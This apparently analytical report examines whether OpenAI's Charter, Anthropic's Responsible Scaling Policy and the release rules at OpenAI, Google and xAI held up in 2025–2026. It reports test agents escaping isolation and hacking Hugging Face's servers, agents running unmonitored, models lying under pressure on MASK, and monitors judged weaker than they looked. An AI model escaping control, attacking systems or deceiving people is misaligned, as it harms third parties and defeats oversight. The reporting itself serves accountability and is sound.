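Many people have read more into it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the corporation as having to "adopt" the Charter, and concluded that OpenAI had renewed its promise to stop competing and to assist. Other commentators wrote that the deal had preserved the commitment, or that the Charter was binding. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got." But Not For Private Gain also pointed out that the clause would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate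 of incorporation, and it isn't.

A lawyer could still argue that the words "will use" have some legal effect. The memorandum calls its paragraphs "representations", and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, states in it that he relied on them. If OpenAI published the Charter while ignoring it, Bonta could say that OpenAI had misled him. That case would be harder to win than one based on a clear duty to obey the Charter.

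The memorandum doesn't protect the Charter's wording. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the corporation's mission, a cut in the Foundation's special voting rights or a move out of California. Editing the Charter isn't on that list, or on the separate list of changes that need the Foundation's written approval. OpenAI could perhaps delete the promise to stop competing and still comply by publishing the rest, although a court might decide that the memorandum refers to the version online when the parties signed. Taking the Charter down would be a clear breach, which may be why it is still online alongside the new principles.

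The commitments on safety decisions are much firmer. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee must have an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions in this area. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

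These provisions might give the stop-and-assist clause some indirect force. OpenAI wrote the clause to leave time for safety precautions, so whether to invoke it looks like a safety issue, which the directors would have to decide without regard to investors. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security". Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. The Foundation also has a reason to prefer speed, since it will receive additional shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

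When California Attorney General Bonta announced the deal, he said that the concessions would ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He took OpenAI to court just over a year later.

### The charge that the Charter was a smoke screen

The most direct accusation that the Charter served as reputational cover comes from former OpenAI employees. In April 2025 twelve of them, most of whom had worked in safety or policy, asked to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a sworn declaration. Markov called the Charter a "smoke screen" that had helped OpenAI recruit and keep idealistic people but, in his view, had provided no real check on its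 growth.

Markov's evidence about the Charter is partly an inference about Altman's character. OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company, and Markov says Altman lied to staff about how much he knew of this. Markov reasoned that if Altman would lie about that, he had probably also lied about his commitment to the Charter. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what Altman or his co-founders intended in 2018. Markov also had interests on both sides. He had moved to Anthropic, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares, which would lose value if Musk won.

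The joint brief is more useful because it explains how competition could defeat the promise even if everyone had been sincere. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes the argument. Under OpenAI's plan at the time, the non-profit would have given up control and become an ordinary shareholder. The investors who took over would gain nothing by helping a rival, and if OpenAI fell behind, they would want it to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps cutting corners on safety. OpenAI could therefore "no longer credibly commit" to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

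The brief also gives some support to the claim that pledges attract worried researchers. Its signatories said that the Charter's mission had been central to their decision to join, and that some people had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted OpenAI's non-profit control. Twelve people who later became critics aren't a representative sample, but they would know why they joined. Those who would otherwise have gone to Anthropic might have done similar work there.

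OpenAI answered, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It said it was only turning its existing commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". It didn't address the allegations about Altman or the stop-and-assist clause.

Events have partly vindicated OpenAI on the structure. The final deal left the Foundation with the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and a veto over safety decisions. The plan that the former employees attacked included neither. But outside shareholders can now remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote, and the incentive to race that the brief described remains.

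### Why Musk's lawsuit settled nothing about the promises

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected the former employees' brief because its factual claims didn't help with the legal questions then before the court. The lawsuit went ahead. In it, Musk, by then a competitor, accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the non-profit mission he had supported.

A nine-member jury heard the case in the spring of 2026. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Gonzalez Rogers warning the lawyers at the start that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk lost in May because he had missed the legal deadline for filing his claims, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had kept its promises or whether a court can enforce a charter.

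But witnesses at the trial testified under oath, and one gave the best evidence yet that safety oversight at OpenAI has had some effect.

### The committee that asked for delays

Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, so he has no duty to the corporation's investors. On 12 May 2026 he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company.

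The delays are evidence against the critics' bluntest charge, that OpenAI's safety statements have no substance, because a delay costs a company money when rivals are releasing models every few weeks. But Kolter didn't say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the committee prevented a dangerous release or only held one up briefly for more paperwork. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for a major sacrifice.

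The Charter also had little to do with the delays, since it doesn't mention a committee. The committee's powers come from a resolution that the non-profit's board passed in September 2024 and from the agreements with the attorneys general. Any effect OpenAI's promises have had on its conduct here came from giving particular people the power to say no.

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed the worst known failure of its controls. AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required." After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize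 that its own models were behind the attack.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Its approval right covers safety practices during development as well as releases, so it had the authority to intervene, but it is doubtful that it had the means. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization," even though it has a veto over safety decisions.

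OpenAI has done some of what it agreed to do. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had received one of the 2015 grants and later worked at OpenAI, as the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum required such an appointment within a year, and OpenAI made it about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* said the timing looked like a public relations move. It may have been, but Christiano still has a vote on the board, and he knows AI safety far better than most company directors do.

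### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the corporation. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office began investigating after the Hugging Face attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

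Bonta is bringing the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, over OpenAI's assurances about testing and monitoring. In effect, he is accusing the company of using those assurances to protect its reputation. Unlike Musk's claims, his would require a court to compare what OpenAI said about safety with what it did.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If he wins, a developer that makes a misleading safety statement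 could face similar orders.

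## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training a model if it showed certain dangerous abilities and the safeguards for them weren't ready. Anthropic's engineers could test for this trigger, whereas OpenAI has never said whose forecast would trigger its promise to stop competing. Anthropic removed the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it.

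### How the first version worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a set of abilities with the safeguards they called for. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk that somebody would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

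Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would secure its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so that criminals were unlikely to steal them and governments couldn't do so cheaply. It would release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to extract dangerous help from it.

Dangerous abilities can appear in the middle of a training run, so Anthropic tied its tests to "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in method. It would test after every fourfold increase and every three months. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model that showed no warning signs at 99 units would be tested again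 by 396 units, well below 600.

Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or sooner if the test turned out to be too conservative. If the model already had the dangerous capabilities that the test was meant to warn of, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped other developers would adopt the same scheme, starting a "race to the top" in which companies had to solve safety problems before they could build bigger models.

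Anthropic could relax its 2023 promise in two ways. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might also loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. The policy didn't list ordinary commercial competition as a reason to loosen them. In a footnote, Anthropic said it wouldn't count rivals' models as part of the background risk when judging its own, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

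### Looser rules before the third level applied

Anthropic revised the policy three times before rewriting it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the details.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; success on the self-copying tasks leads to more testing, and no longer to ASL-3 automatically |
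| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance; new thresholds for state weapons programmes and for automating AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk reports, company goals and recommendations to the industry replace the promise to pause |

The 2024 changes followed a review in which Anthropic (2026) found that it had broken its own rules in small ways. Its latest tests were three days late, some didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't designed around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and it relaxed several of the rules it had broken. It said that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and that nobody could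 yet calculate the margin with confidence. Those explanations are reasonable, and a company that wanted the policy only for show didn't need to publish the breaches.

The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from its security standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, appeared as news of the model broke. "Quietly" is only half fair, because Anthropic logged the change on its website but described it as a minor revision to a footnote.

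Anthropic argued that the danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people getting help with biological weapons. It said that someone who found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals, could cause this more easily than an employee who stole the weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since 2023 and narrowed the requirement only in the week before it applied.

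The central promise remained in all three revisions. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Holden Karnofsky gives the best account of what the policy changed inside Anthropic. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without "something very much like the RSP", Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons.

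Much of that resistance depends on classifiers, separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers for signs of weapons work. Researchers prioritized them largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partner companies that sell Anthropic's models to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky credits the policy with making it clear across the company that this goal mattered. He also says that staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew they would have to explain it in the next public report.

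The results on security were more mixed. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes it slower to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many duller improvements. Some staff had believed that ASL-3 meant protecting the weights even from technical employees with authorized access, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower standard, which does not require protection from sophisticated insiders, even without the new network controls. If so, the May 2025 revision replaced a target that Anthropic was going to miss with one that it had already more or less met.

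Karnofsky doesn't estimate the cost of all this and isn't sure that the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort. It is also unclear how well that work succeeded. One commenter on his post guessed that anybody could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, though the commenter had spent only about five hours thinking about it. More seriously, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its estimate of the past risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

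Even so, Karnofsky's account is much better evidence that a voluntary promise changed engineering than anyone has produced for OpenAI's Charter. He has reasons to defend his employer, but he describes particular systems and decisions, and he volunteers the failures too.

### What replaced the promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. In 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

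Anthropic justifies dropping the promise by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy mainly requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

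In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless rival, which is also the situation where OpenAI's promise to stop competing is weakest.

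### The reasons for dropping it

Karnofsky's main argument concerns the levels above ASL-3. Anthropic had given few details of them, but people generally understood that they would require protecting the weights from government hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have such security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would amount to a pause.

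Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he thought it would do the public little good while rivals carried on. He had felt pressure to find that models lacked the abilities in question for this reason, and he wanted to remove that pressure.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it was handling the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own, and it published a report on that risk anyway.

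Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone", which may last a long time, in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but nobody can yet show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone in such a situation would look alarmist and mostly help its competitors. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

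Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to *TIME* by saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards and to give legislators something to copy. Legislators have partly done so. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky concedes that no legislature has come close to requiring a pause.

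### A failed test or an honest revision?

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient. Anthropic did discard the most demanding part of its policy when it expected that part to become very inconvenient, but it didn't do so easily, as Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. Hermle and Leicht also expected the pressure to come from investors and suppliers, whereas Karnofsky and Kaplan talk about rivals. This difference may be small, since investors would presumably object to a pause because rivals would overtake the company.

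Critics have a good case that the promise failed the only test that called for a major sacrifice. ASL-3 took hard work, but Anthropic could meet it, or at least the version it settled on, without pausing. The next levels were the first that looked likely to force a pause, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching them. In 2023 it had committed to arranging its finances so that it could afford to pause. If a pause would still have been extremely damaging in 2026, either Anthropic hadn't prepared enough or no amount of planning could have been enough. Anthropic also knew it had rivals in 2023, and it wrote the footnote about them anyway.

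The best evidence that the revision was honest is that Anthropic had an easier way to protect its reputation. It could have kept the promise and continued to find that its models were just below the threshold for pausing. The tests had become subjective enough to allow this, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. Instead, it published wording that plainly gave up the promise, and it received a lot of criticism for doing so. TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

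Anthropic's honesty in 2026 doesn't settle whether it had misled people before then. Karnofsky writes that the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The closest passage in the first version is the emergency clause, which is about rogue states and imminent catastrophe and is much narrower. Karnofsky does accept that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers didn't, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

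In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. He said they had also brushed aside his warning that security against state hackers was out of reach. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. One commenter was astonished that people could discuss the change at such length without mentioning the financial interests involved.

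Both readings are partly right. Anthropic probably did come to believe that pausing alone would be a mistake, and it said so before it had to. But for more than two years, people had trusted the company, and perhaps joined it, because it promised a sacrifice that it turned out to be unwilling to make. The critics are right that the promise to pause served as reputational cover, whether or not anyone intended it to, but this isn't true of the work on ASL-3.

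### METR's reviews of the new Risk Reports

Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer required a pause. The August 2026 Risk Report lends his prediction some support. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed some embarrassing lapses, including a case of AI agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. TheZvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, credited Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing things it didn't have to.

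METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

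This is little reassurance, because models keep getting more capable. The original policy was meant for the point when limited abilities would no longer justify going ahead. The review was also fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR isn't a complete outsider either, since it advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

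In November, after seeing much more of the company's private data, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automating AI research. Dramatic acceleration of AI research was one of the abilities that Karnofsky had feared would force a pause under the old policy. Crossing the early warning threshold isn't the same as crossing the final one, but it suggests that when Anthropic dropped the promise, it was close to the point where keeping it could have meant pausing.

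Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He said AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026), he called the speed a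 warning sign. The first Responsible Scaling Policy was also based on the idea that safeguards should keep up with AI's abilities, but in 2023 Anthropic had promised to act on that idea on its own.

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has mainly committed itself to outside scrutiny. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and METR staff began doing so in October. Anthropic also has a separate document for California's law, which the state can enforce. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

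None of these measures for outside scrutiny obliges Anthropic to slow down. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still includes the appendix on competitors, but the appendix applies only in the narrow circumstances described above. In April, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei had published his essay only two months before, so the comparison with the previous year could not show whether the company had begun to follow his advice. Under its current policy, Anthropic could ignore that advice without breaking a commitment.

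## Release rules at OpenAI, Google and xAI when a model was ready to ship

No model had tested Anthropic's promise to pause when the company dropped it. At OpenAI, Google and xAI, written safety rules have applied to models that were ready to sell, and critics say that each company got around its rules or broke them. But OpenAI has also delayed one model and shelved another over safety, which counts against the view that the rules are only for show.

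### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model counts as High in an area if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

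In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI promises not to release a model it classes as High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model it classes as Critical needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

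OpenAI staff test each new frontier model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to follow it. Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee had asked for two delays by May 2026.

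The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers less than the 2023 original. OpenAI removed persuasion, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage policies. It also moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of research topics, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

### If a rival releases a risky model

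In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

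Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since anyone it failed to stop could have used the rival's model instead. Anthropic ruled out this kind of reasoning in 2023 because it could start a race to the bottom.

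The duty to announce the change is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, but OpenAI may be able to avoid it. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. It could accept weaker safeguards for that reason without formally lowering the requirement. OpenAI didn't cite the clause in any of the cases below.

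### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed phrase

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI says this was its first launch of a model it treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

For a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse by customers and separate safeguards against misalignment. According to Fortune (2026), the misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from going rogue, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

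OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for this autonomy.

In the framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a table column that describes risks. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was unambiguous, and they seem to be right about the requirement itself. OpenAI's account of what it meant is not absurd, though, because another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a suggested response to long-range autonomy in a model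 that is already High in some area.

OpenAI was less careful about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It couldn't show that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It couldn't reliably measure the model's autonomy either, but it released the model without the extra safeguards for autonomy.

A weak point in the critics' case is that the framework requires the misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", so selling the model to customers wouldn't trigger the requirement unless OpenAI's own staff were using it widely. They may well have been, since it is a coding tool and OpenAI employs many programmers. OpenAI didn't use this defence in the accounts by Fortune and Gallagher.

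The dispute was also a legal one, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bans misleading statements about compliance. But no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation; OpenAI was worth $730 billion at the time.

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI says this document and its Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, but that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and sometimes goes beyond the law. This could make it harder to argue that a breach of the Preparedness Framework is also illegal.

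By August, OpenAI was saying that California's law should go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### Google's Deep Think and the tests of an older model

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

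The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

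That inference is plausible, but it depends largely on the timing. Google's first answer is inadequate even if true, because the rule covers any material increase in performance, including one from the same underlying model. A jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is surely material, although a reasoning test is weak evidence about dangerous abilities.

If Google did run more evaluations, it may have complied with the rule, since the wording Gallagher quotes calls for evaluations and doesn't mention publishing them. But outsiders could not verify that it had run them, and the company had already drawn complaints in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

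### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's first draft of a safety framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version that followed in August, six months after xAI's own deadline, contained an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that works out what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else.

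One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

As Gallagher reports it, xAI's rule has no exception for coding models. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control is greater with systems that act for themselves, such as coding agents, than with systems that only talk. xAI had published the rule only a week before the release and didn't amend it in that time. It could have argued that a test of what a model says under pressure is a poor guide to how it writes software, which might be a good reason to amend the rule.

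xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which met the company's limit but still lied on 49% of the test. (Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but it is below the limit only if it is a rate of lying.) On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score by about three percentage points either way, so the model's true rate might be over the limit.

xAI's case is the clearest breach because the company had committed itself to a number on a known test. OpenAI could argue about what a phrase meant, and Google about whether old tests covered an update. A company that expects to have trouble keeping its rules therefore has a reason to write vague ones.

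Gallagher wants someone other than the AI companies to write the rules, as in accounting, where a non-profit board of experts sets the standards for American companies' accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also cites Dean Ball, who disagrees because he thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules in a statute, but it doesn't excuse the companies in these disputes, which had written their own rules recently, in OpenAI's case ten months earlier.

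### GPT-6 Astra, the first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability.

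OpenAI confirmed the rating three weeks later and described the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

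| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| From July | After the Hugging Face attack, stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, until it had secured them; paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out a Critical rating; paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
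| 28 August | Restarted the large run that it had paused |
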